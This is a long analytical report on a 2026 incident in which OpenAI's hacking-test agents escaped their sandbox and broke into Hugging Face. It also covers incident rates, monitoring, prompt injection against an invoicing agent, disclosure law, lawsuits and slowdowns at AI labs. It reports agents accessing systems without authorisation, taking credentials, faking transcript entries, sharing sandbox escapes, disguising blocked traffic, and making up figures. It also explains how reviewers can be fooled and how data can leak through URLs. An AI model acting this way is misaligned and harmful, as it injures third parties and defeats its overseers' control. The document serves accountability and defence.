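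No single rate describes how often this happens. The UK Institute saw it in 9 of 43 runs, while Anthropic found a handful of cases in 141,006. The two searches counted different things. The Institute included any unsanctioned action that affected real people, whereas Anthropic looked for compromised systems in runs that might never have connected to the internet. A business that wanted a rate for its own agent would have to measure it on its own tasks.

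### What businesses hand over

Surveys of how many companies "use AI" are a poor test of the third premise, because they count a chat assistant that drafts letters the same way as an agent that can pay bills. The figure of 200,000 companies that use Hugging Face has the same problem, since many of them may only run a model that sorts photographs and has no password or way to send anything.

Any one business, though, can check how much access its own AI has. Binance had an internal AI tool with enough access to help an attacker reach engineers' computers. Even OpenAI, which builds such agents for a living, was generous with access and had given its agents shared credentials for the package store. A business can end up in this position without being careless, because most of the commercial appeal of agents lies in tasks that require credentials, such as paying a bill.

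Agents have picked up credentials that nobody gave them, as they did with the 14 Hugging Face tokens in July. A business that lists the access it has granted may therefore underestimate what its agent can reach, particularly if staff have left passwords in old emails and shared documents.

### The objection from test conditions

The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge. The agents in July worked in conditions that no customer would meet, and that had almost nothing in common with those of an agent that files expenses. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards and told the agents to hack. A prototype that it never meant to release did most of the damage, and many of the tasks were probably impossible. Some agents were also allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's products permit.

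OpenAI also tested what would have happened with the safeguards on. Its filters would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. The instructions and surrounding software that customers get could reduce the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task by more than 99%. OpenAI also ran its reviewing model over records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

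A reviewer that misses some dangerous actions can still be good at stopping break-ins, because a break-in takes many steps and the defender may need to catch only one. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions and a break-in requires ten of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

Anthropic's evidence supports the same conclusion. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. If this is right, the July episode was a failure of laboratory safety and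 is weak evidence about how an office assistant would behave.

This is a strong objection, but its numbers come with caveats. OpenAI called its experiments preliminary and wrote that the tendency "can" drop that far, so a drop of that size is possible but not guaranteed. It also measured the drop using the set-ups of its own products, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. A business that builds an agent directly on the model has to supply its own instructions. OpenAI recommends that customers use the reviewing model but doesn't require it.

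A hundredfold drop might also leave some risk. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is seven. One agent was enough to find the 14 tokens and post them for the rest. But seven agents might never have started a message board, in which case the safeguards would have prevented more than the figure suggests.

The one-in-ten-million calculation fails for a different reason: misses are not independent. If an agent describes each step as routine maintenance, a reviewer that believes it once will probably believe it again. In July, an agent described its change to Hugging Face's code in similarly harmless terms. OpenAI advises other organisations never to assume that any single control is fully robust.

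Anthropic's search also has gaps. Its first attempt missed a set of transcripts involving internet access, including the one from January, and the larger search relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct. More importantly, the search tested for severe incidents, so lesser ones could be common without changing its result.

### Cases from ordinary internal use

Less serious incidents did occur in everyday work. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.6. When writing code or operating a computer through its screen, the model at times took risky actions without asking permission. In rare cases it sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. During pilot use inside Anthropic, it aggressively acquired authentication tokens. Anthropic rated the model's overall risk as "very low but not negligible". The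 October account of Claude's actions on real websites is also based partly on internal use.

These cases answer the objection because they involve sending emails and logging in to services, which businesses want agents to do. They show that an agent can exceed its authority without being given a hacking task.

These incidents leave much unproved. None was a long intrusion, and without a total, "rare" could mean one task in a hundred or one in a million. An AI company's own staff may pilot an early version of a model, with different restraints from the version customers get. Anthropic's October list combines incidents from evaluations and internal use, so the most serious one, running commands on a server through a software flaw, may not have come from everyday work.

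No known case fully supports the argument. The Medicare agent broke into a server while doing an ordinary task, but it ran without typical production safeguards. Opus 4.6 was given ordinary tasks in pilot use and did nothing comparable. The argument would be much stronger if a customer's agent had carried out a serious break-in during routine work with all its safeguards on. Without such a case, the evidence suggests that a business's own agent will occasionally send unauthorised emails and borrow logins, and that the risk of anything like the July episode is small and poorly measured.

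The objection does not apply to the other three exposures. Safeguards on a business's own agent do not protect it from somebody else's test or from a supplier that loses control of its servers. They do matter when an attacker takes over a tool, but the attacker is trying to defeat them and sometimes succeeds. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described people abusing its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic thinks the larger danger is that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets at every stage of an operation, rather than that it will write attack code at scale.

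### An invoicing agent with three permissions

These risks would build up at a hypothetical company that receives 50 invoices a day, averaging $2,000 each. An agent reads them in a shared mailbox, checks them against orders, pays them through the company's bank login and looks up unfamiliar suppliers on the web. The login allows payments of up to $150,000 a day, and an accountant checks the bank statement every Friday.

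Suppose first that the agent can only read the mailbox and list bills for a person to pay. It can still do damage, because anyone can send it text. Lee describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the AI takes it for a legitimate order. A fake invoice might contain white text on a white background saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent repeats this in its list, and a person pays the wrong account. The loss is limited to payments that the person does not question.

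An agent with permission to send email can also send information outside the company. If it follows instructions in the hidden text, it can attach the last year's invoices to a reply, or write to customers from a genuine company address and ask them to pay into a new account. In the second case, the first victims would be customers who have no agent and never agreed to one.

A mistake with the payment login costs money directly. Thieves who redirected as much as the bank's limit allows would get $150,000 a day, or $750,000 by Friday. Patient thieves would leave the real bills alone, since unpaid suppliers complain. Those bills come to $100,000 a day, so the thieves could take the remaining $50,000 a day, or $250,000 over the week. The amount at risk depends on the bank's limit and the accountant's habits, and hardly at all on how capable the agent is. If the login could only prepare payments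 for approval, the loss would be limited to the fraudulent payments the approver missed.

The bank would see nothing odd, because the payments come from the right login. As Lee puts it, successful authentication does not guarantee that the work is legitimate.

Web access is nearly harmless by itself, but combining it with the mailbox permission gives information a second way to leave, even if the agent cannot send email. Willison (2026), in *15th July 2026*, explains how this works for chat assistants that hold private data and can open web pages. An attacker uses text to instruct the assistant to add the private data to the end of an address on the attacker's site and visit it, then reads the data in the site's records of visits. Anthropic had tried to prevent this in Claude by letting it open only addresses that came from the user or from its search tool, but Ayush Paul found that Claude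 could also follow addresses embedded in web pages.

Many services let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. An agent that can read the mailbox and open links could also use these resets to get into accounts registered to that address, including accounts that nobody thought of when they set the agent up.

| Permission added | What can now go wrong | Who bears most of the loss |
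|---|---|---|
| Reading the mailbox | Hostile text enters and corrupts the payment list | The company, up to what a person fails to notice |
| Sending email | Private files leave, and customers get false requests in the company's name | The company and its customers |
| Paying through the bank login | Money leaves without anyone approving it | The company, up to the daily limit until somebody checks |
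| Opening web pages | Data leaves inside web addresses, and the agent can enter other people's accounts | The company and outsiders |

The last of these can happen without an attacker. Suppose a supplier stops attaching its invoices and puts them on a website that requires a login. The agent has no login, but an email from two years ago contains an access token that the supplier sent to a colleague who has since left. The agent uses the token because its task is to get the invoice paid on time. This is close to what Anthropic reported in October, when Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee.

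Published rates give a rough idea of how often this might happen. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single responses) and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. If the invoicing agent needs 40 completions for each invoice and handles 50 invoices a day, it will produce 500,000 completions in a year of 250 working days. At those rates, the company could expect fewer than 50 circumvented restrictions and less than one unauthorised transfer a year.

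Both numbers are upper limits, and most circumventions would probably be trivial. But the numbers come from a different model doing different work, and they include only what the monitoring caught. They also exclude attacks by outsiders, whose frequency depends on how many people send the company fake invoices. A company that handles a hundred times as many invoices would have limits a hundred times as high, even with the same agent and safeguards.

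In the old token example, the supplier's records would show the former employee's name and the invoicing company's network, but not the agent, so the supplier would call the company.

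## Who answers for an intrusion no person ordered

The supplier can call the company because the company gave the agent its job. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents the job of breaking into Hugging Face, so it was less clear who owed anything to whom afterwards. A developer whose agent enters someone's server might have a duty to warn the server's owner, tell the authorities and the public what happened, and compensate anyone who suffered a loss. In 2026 American law required little warning or disclosure, and courts had barely begun to address compensation.

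### Warning the affected organisation

Every US state requires businesses to tell people if an intruder takes certain kinds of their personal data. If the agents had taken such data in July, Hugging Face would have had to tell its users. These laws do not require the intruder to tell the victim, presumably because legislators had criminals in mind. Unlike a criminal, a developer that finds its own agent's intrusion in its records may be willing to disclose it, and may be the only party that knows about it.

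OpenAI notified some affected parties much faster than others. Staff warned Hugging Face on 20 July, the day they found its credentials among the agents' files, but took 29 days to write to Services Australia after documenting the Medicare break-in. Anyone could presumably have used the same flaw as the agent during those weeks, because the agency's staff could still confirm it in mid-September. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's own network first browsed the German wiki on 21 June. In early September OpenAI was still notifying the parties its models had affected less seriously.

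A late warning is also harder to check. If a site deletes its access logs after 60 days, its owner has to take the developer's word for what an agent did there 12 weeks ago.

In a letter of 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other members of Congress asked OpenAI how often its internal models had overstepped their boundaries in the past year. They also asked how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to the affected third parties, to any government body or to the public (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). On 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not explained what became of the credentials and data the models took, which is what an affected organisation most needs to know.

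### Telling the authorities and the public

The most relevant American law is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The publicly known effects of the July attack are far below those thresholds.

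The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count. This kind fits better, because some agents faked entries in their transcripts and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deceit. But METR saw no agent use the fake entries to hide an intrusion, and OpenAI could argue that cheating on a hacking test is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

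OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, describes how the company complies with this law and with a European code of practice. Staff are supposed to detect possible incidents, investigate them and decide whether any law requires a report. The document mostly covers released models, and internal models only in some cases, so it fits the unreleased prototype poorly. It defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Hacking is not on that list, although downloading four private code repositories closely resembles theft.

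Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wanted legislators to expand those laws because voluntary disclosure has limits. The European code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki activity doesn't fit cleanly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

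OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face intrusion one day after making the connection. It deserves some credit for disclosing it so soon, but it could hardly have kept quiet for long because Hugging Face's investigators already had the name of an OpenAI server.

It is less clear what OpenAI told the authorities. The FBI declined to comment when Combs contacted it for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, and Casar wrote in September that OpenAI named no agency in its reply to his questions. Within days of the announcement, Casar had called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

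### A security incident or a research finding

In the wiki case, by contrast, nobody outside OpenAI had publicly connected the agents with the company, and it acknowledged the episode only after the outside researchers had published their report. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

SiliconANGLE quotes OpenAI as saying it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be written up in publications such as its models' system cards. The Hugging Face attack went through the usual incident response because it had breached the security of two companies. The wiki activity looked to OpenAI like more of a behaviour it had already described in its research.

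This view has some merit. The agents didn't break into anything on the wiki, and a company that declared a security incident every time a model did something odd would soon stop noticing the serious ones. But "misalignment" is a reason why a model did something, while "security incident" describes what happened to somebody's systems, so one event can be both, as the attack on Hugging Face was.

The wiki activity was arguably both too. SiliconANGLE reports that agents used the pages to share ways of escaping the sandbox, including one that disguised blocked requests as traffic to a legitimate Microsoft address. If OpenAI's visitors read those pages in June, they read about holes in their own company's containment more than two weeks before agents in the hacking evaluation reached the internet on 8 July. That would be a security problem even if the wiki's owner had not minded the posts.

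OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of concerning behaviour, and Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI will publish |
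|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, with no deadline reported |

If colleagues overrule an employee who wants to disclose an incident, the employee can go to senior leadership. OpenAI says it favours transparency when it is unsure how important a case is, and that it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends. Security, legal obligations and the need to let others fix a flaw can delay the details.

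The wiki edits stopped on 22 June. Twelve business days later was 9 July, two days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Writing a public report by then might have led someone at OpenAI to ask where else the agents had been, though Hugging Face would not have learned from the report that it was in danger.

However, the framework might well not have resulted in a report by then, because OpenAI says the slow track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. OpenAI's deadlines are therefore looser for the kind of case the reporter asked Altman about than for behaviour within the company.

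*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from one of the first six reports. An internal model answering questions about earnings figures searched public code for leaked keys, found one and used it. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. OpenAI filed this as misalignment, a label broad enough to include what the key's owner might call unauthorised access.

Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six incidents to October, eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI wrote that it had observed the behaviour in the last six months, which can be true only if staff noticed the oldest cases long after they happened.

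The framework is voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI can change the deadlines when it likes, but it would take a legal risk by ignoring them while they are in effect, because state consumer-protection laws generally forbid companies from misleading the public about their practices.

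### The official letters

The first letter came on 31 July, two days after Altman's remark. In it, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published the letter. Ogles and Ramirez were troubled that the company had apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened. They also pointed out that safety restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders trying to use the models to investigate a break-in.

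Fifteen Republican attorneys general, from states including Iowa, Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, were much sharper in a letter dated 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including any about earlier intrusions by its models, and to protect staff who report wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop every evaluation that prompts models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it had such tests under control. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

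Casar's letter a week later contained 23 questions and a request to publish the logs, with answers due by 24 August. He and his colleagues asked whether OpenAI believed it had identified every unauthorised action its models took, and if not, why not. This is a better question than the one Altman got on Capitol Hill, because "there could be" would not answer it.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and pointed Casar to a conference talk, its own account of the incident and the reports by METR, Hugging Face and JFrog. Two days later, Casar called the reply insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs, and he listed questions it had not answered, including how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. He also objected that OpenAI had limited the outside reviewers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the attack on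 OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked why OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki activity and when it had told the board's Safety and Security Committee about the breaches, and he requested answers by 24 September. He wrote that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime" and argued for his own bill on independent audits.

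None of these letters was a subpoena, so OpenAI could choose how much to disclose. State attorneys general can go further. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August for all potentially relevant documents, to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta had unusual leverage over OpenAI because he had cleared its restructuring the year before under a binding agreement that included security commitments.

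### Whether "rogue" moves the blame

Many journalists and politicians described the agents as "rogue". Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, thought this word let OpenAI avoid blame. Combs quotes her as saying that she would have expected someone to go to prison, but the press was discussing rogue models, "not what OpenAI just did". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container. He said people would demand accountability and stronger guardrails rather than marvel at the chemical.

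The argument is that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention to their choices and away from those of people at OpenAI. Staff switched off the production safeguards, gave the sandbox a package store with an internet connection, and decided when to run the tests. Above the Law made the related complaint that alarm about AI as an existential threat had crowded out the question of law enforcement.

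Defenders of OpenAI can reply that a bad result does not prove bad conduct. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that an agent may, without malice, pursue its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope, and that the legal position is harder than for a human who knowingly did the same. A developer is negligent only if it failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. OpenAI tried to keep the agents offline, but they escaped through previously unknown flaws. Chen said that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that OpenAI could also change some things internally.

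This reply is fairly strong for the period before agents first reached the internet in late May. It is weaker from 21 June, when someone at OpenAI was looking at a stranger's website full of the agents' posts, and weaker still after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

A rule of thumb from American negligence law helps here. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

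B < P × L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pausing the hacking tests for two weeks would have cost OpenAI $1 million and that a harmful escape would have cost other people $10 million. OpenAI should then have paused if the chance of such an escape was above 10%. In April a careful manager might have put that chance below 1%. After 5 July a figure under 10% would have been hard to defend, since agents had already reached the internet and taken over a server in similar tests.

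OpenAI's hacking tests stopped for about two days in July, and the company took some care before restarting them, so Casar was not quite right that evaluations continued after each alert. But the agents soon got out again, and nobody had checked where they had gone the first time. OpenAI said its leaders had missed the June findings or their significance, but that is a poor legal excuse because courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to the company.

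The attack can therefore fairly be called "rogue" in the sense that no person ordered it, but that doesn't mean nobody could have prevented it. The early alerts make a good case for negligence in July, although a judge or jury would have to avoid hindsight bias and would hear evidence that OpenAI has not published.

### Who has sued

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, rather than Hugging Face, brought the first known suit on 29 September. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

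Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm".

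That removes one defence but does not prove the rest of the case. A developer may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, and LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The early alerts bear on what OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The published timeline supports the claim that OpenAI knew agents were getting out, but it does not show that anyone knew they were entering Hugging Face, and a court might require proof of that.

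LASST may also have to explain why it is entitled to sue. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of a computer or data sue for damages if they suffered a loss, and the computers belonged to other people.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta avoids the problem of intent by relying on broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue systems as science fiction. He alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by promising safeguards and monitoring it did not have, and that it ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks.

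The claim that OpenAI misled people helps with a difficulty that MLex (2026) identified in August. Consumer-protection laws mainly cover products and what companies tell their buyers, and OpenAI never sold the prototype or the test. But it did sell ChatGPT while making public statements about safety, so Bonta can argue that customers relied on those statements. He would then need to prove that the statements were misleading, but not that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face.

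Bonta also accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes him as saying the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If a court agrees, those responses would damage OpenAI more than its thin reply to Casar, because subpoenas are legally binding.

Bonta's complaint newly alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes these as escapes from containment. Neither description means that 80 companies were hacked, since an agent might escape and touch nothing, or escape once and enter several accounts. The number also can't be compared with the more than 100 organisations OpenAI notified, because that figure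 counts affected organisations rather than losses of control.

California's unfair-competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Eighty violations would bring at most $200,000, less than OpenAI spends in a day searching its records. If the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the maximum for a million customers would be $2.5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

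Civil penalties would not compensate Hugging Face. Neither it nor the Modal customer whose environment the agents took over is a plaintiff in either suit. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that experts see the company that created an agent as the obvious target for a civil suit, but think plaintiffs might also sue whoever deployed it or the company that suffered the breach. The defendants could then sue each other. In the July case, OpenAI both created and deployed the agents, which makes it simpler than most future cases will be.

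Neither suit had led to a publicly known ruling by early December, and no prosecutor is known to have brought charges. The News International's *Sam Altman faces new legal risks as OpenAI uncovers hacks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that investors were already weighing the legal risk while OpenAI tried to raise tens of billions of dollars.

### The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act

Some members of Congress want to make such suits easier. On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). On 19 November the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That outline appears to be the basis of the SAFE AI Act, which as of early December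 was a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. OpenAI's best argument under the federal hacking statute is that nobody meant the agents to enter Hugging Face, but that lack of intent would bring the case within the draft's rule.

Hugging Face could then sue without finding a person who wanted the break-in. If the rule applied no matter how careful the developer had been, as lawmakers often provide for very dangerous activities, OpenAI would have to pay even if the first escape had come without warning. Supporters can argue that the developer chose to run the test and can insure against it, while Hugging Face had no say. Opponents can argue that a developer that pays the same whether or not it was careful may feel less blamed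 for carelessness, though it would still save money by preventing intrusions.

A plaintiff would still have to show which model did the damage and how much the damage cost. A company that had to rebuild its servers could easily show the cost, but the owner of a wiki who spent June deleting posts would find it hard.

The rule would be harder to apply to the invoicing agent that used a former employee's token. Its developer did not intend that, but the company using the agent chose the task, gave it the mailbox and left the old token there. If only the developer had to pay, the company would have less reason to remove old tokens from its mailbox. Legislators would need to decide how to divide the damages between the two.

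## Remedies: slower development, tighter containment and stronger defences

A liability rule compensates the victims of an intrusion and gives developers a reason to prevent another, but it leaves them to work out how. The preventive measures that people proposed after July target different stages of the events that led to the break-in. Slower development would affect how the models are trained and tested, better containment would make it harder for agents to escape the sandbox, and stronger defences at other companies would make it harder for agents to do what they did after escaping.

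### What Altman meant by pacing

Altman explained the idea on an episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best, released the day before he told reporters on Capitol Hill that AI needed pacing. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* quotes him as saying that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". In computer security, hardening a system means removing its weaknesses before somebody exploits them. On this view, the pace of new models should depend on how fast hospitals, banks and software makers can fix the flaws those models could find.

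A pause is simpler than pacing, because the developer stops for a time. Pacing could require a pause, a later release date, or no change at all if defences were improving quickly. Altman gave no speed limit and no way to measure how hardened society is, so nobody could show that a developer was going too fast by his standard.

By September Altman was tying the speed of development to companies' controls instead, and in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) he expected companies like his to slow their releases so that those controls could catch up with their models. Progress on controls is easier to check than the readiness of society, since a developer can test its own monitoring. This approach also lets the developer judge when it may speed up again.

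Altman had already written that AI development might need slowing before the break-in gave him a vivid reason to repeat the idea. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in June an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development* nonetheless described the podcast as the first time Altman had accepted that AI might need pacing.

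### Why developers want to slow down together

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and so asks for less than many headlines implied. It had 1,224 signatories, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Altman didn't, although OpenAI endorsed it.

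The signatories were mainly worried that AI would soon automate AI research, and that models would then improve faster than people could understand or control them. An agent that breaks into a website to cheat on a test is a much more limited problem, and a developer can do a good deal about it on its own.

A developer that slows down alone risks losing ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose, with invented scores, that two labs each get 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they slowed down.

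An agreement helps only if each lab can check that the other is keeping it, which is a good reason to build the tools for checking early. But the model exaggerates the difficulty, because real labs choose repeatedly whether to slow down and can watch each other as they do. One lab can slow down first and speed up later if nobody follows.

Altman named two further obstacles on the podcast. One was regulatory capture, where established companies shape the rules to keep newcomers out. The other was collusion, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. On 4 September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (New York State Assembly, 2026), but their call does not protect the labs from federal antitrust law.

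Not every leading company wanted an agreement. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against having superintelligence "restricted to a few institutions". If Meta kept racing, the labs that slowed down would be in the position of the lab that scores 1.

### The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for an agreement. Right after the break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then halted reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed these steps on 18 August and added that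 the company's largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, but the largest had still not restarted by 26 August.

According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It was also responding to concerns about Astra, a model then in development that had no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. The framework already committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level, which partly explains the slowdown. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right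 tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A pause of the same length could have prevented the July attack if OpenAI had begun it on 5 July instead of restarting its hacking evaluations on 7 July. But the two weeks would have helped only if staff had used them to investigate where the agents had been. If they had just rebuilt the Artifactory server and resumed on 19 July, still treating the episode as a software vulnerability, the agents might well have escaped later that month.

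Anthropic's delay was longer but applied only to pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of text and other data. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off this stage by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

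The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The postponement could plausibly be much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies have not stopped.

Two or three extra days do almost nothing to help a hospital harden its systems, but Anthropic's own engineers get the full six weeks to improve security before the training starts. The delay therefore does little of what Altman described on the podcast, though it could improve containment at Anthropic a fair amount.

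### Tighter containment at OpenAI

OpenAI organised its plan around containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Each part corresponds to something that went wrong before or during the attack.

| What went wrong | OpenAI's remedy | Position in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a package store that had its own connection | Stronger sandboxes, and network controls that should hold even if agents take over one service | Network controls built for riskier work; many workloads still waiting to move |
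| Nobody had switched on monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these evaluations | Monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| Staff saw warning signs but did not act on what they meant | Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it | Alerts page staff automatically; fully automatic shutdown remains a goal |
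| Agents kept at impossible tasks and took orders from each other | Training that rewards an agent for stopping safely, reporting a broken task or distrusting unauthorised instructions | Under way |

The isolation work is the most important remedy, because the agents could not have searched for anyone's credentials if they had stayed offline. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent permissions. On 18 August it said that it "now" required stronger isolation for its sandboxes, but eight days later it said that it was still implementing this. Both statements can be true, since a company can adopt a requirement before all of its systems meet it.

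The monitoring starts with detectors that need little computing power and inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

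An hour would have been fast enough for some of the July events. Agents went from one Hugging Face server to administrative access in less than 13 hours, so a pause after the first hour could have prevented most of the damage there. An hour might have been too slow at Organization 1, where the agents uploaded their first file 45 minutes after finding a credential. These comparisons assume that the system detects the first suspicious step and that staff follow the rule even on a weekend.

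Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of what the monitored agents use, so monitoring agents that run on 1,000 chips would take about 200 more.

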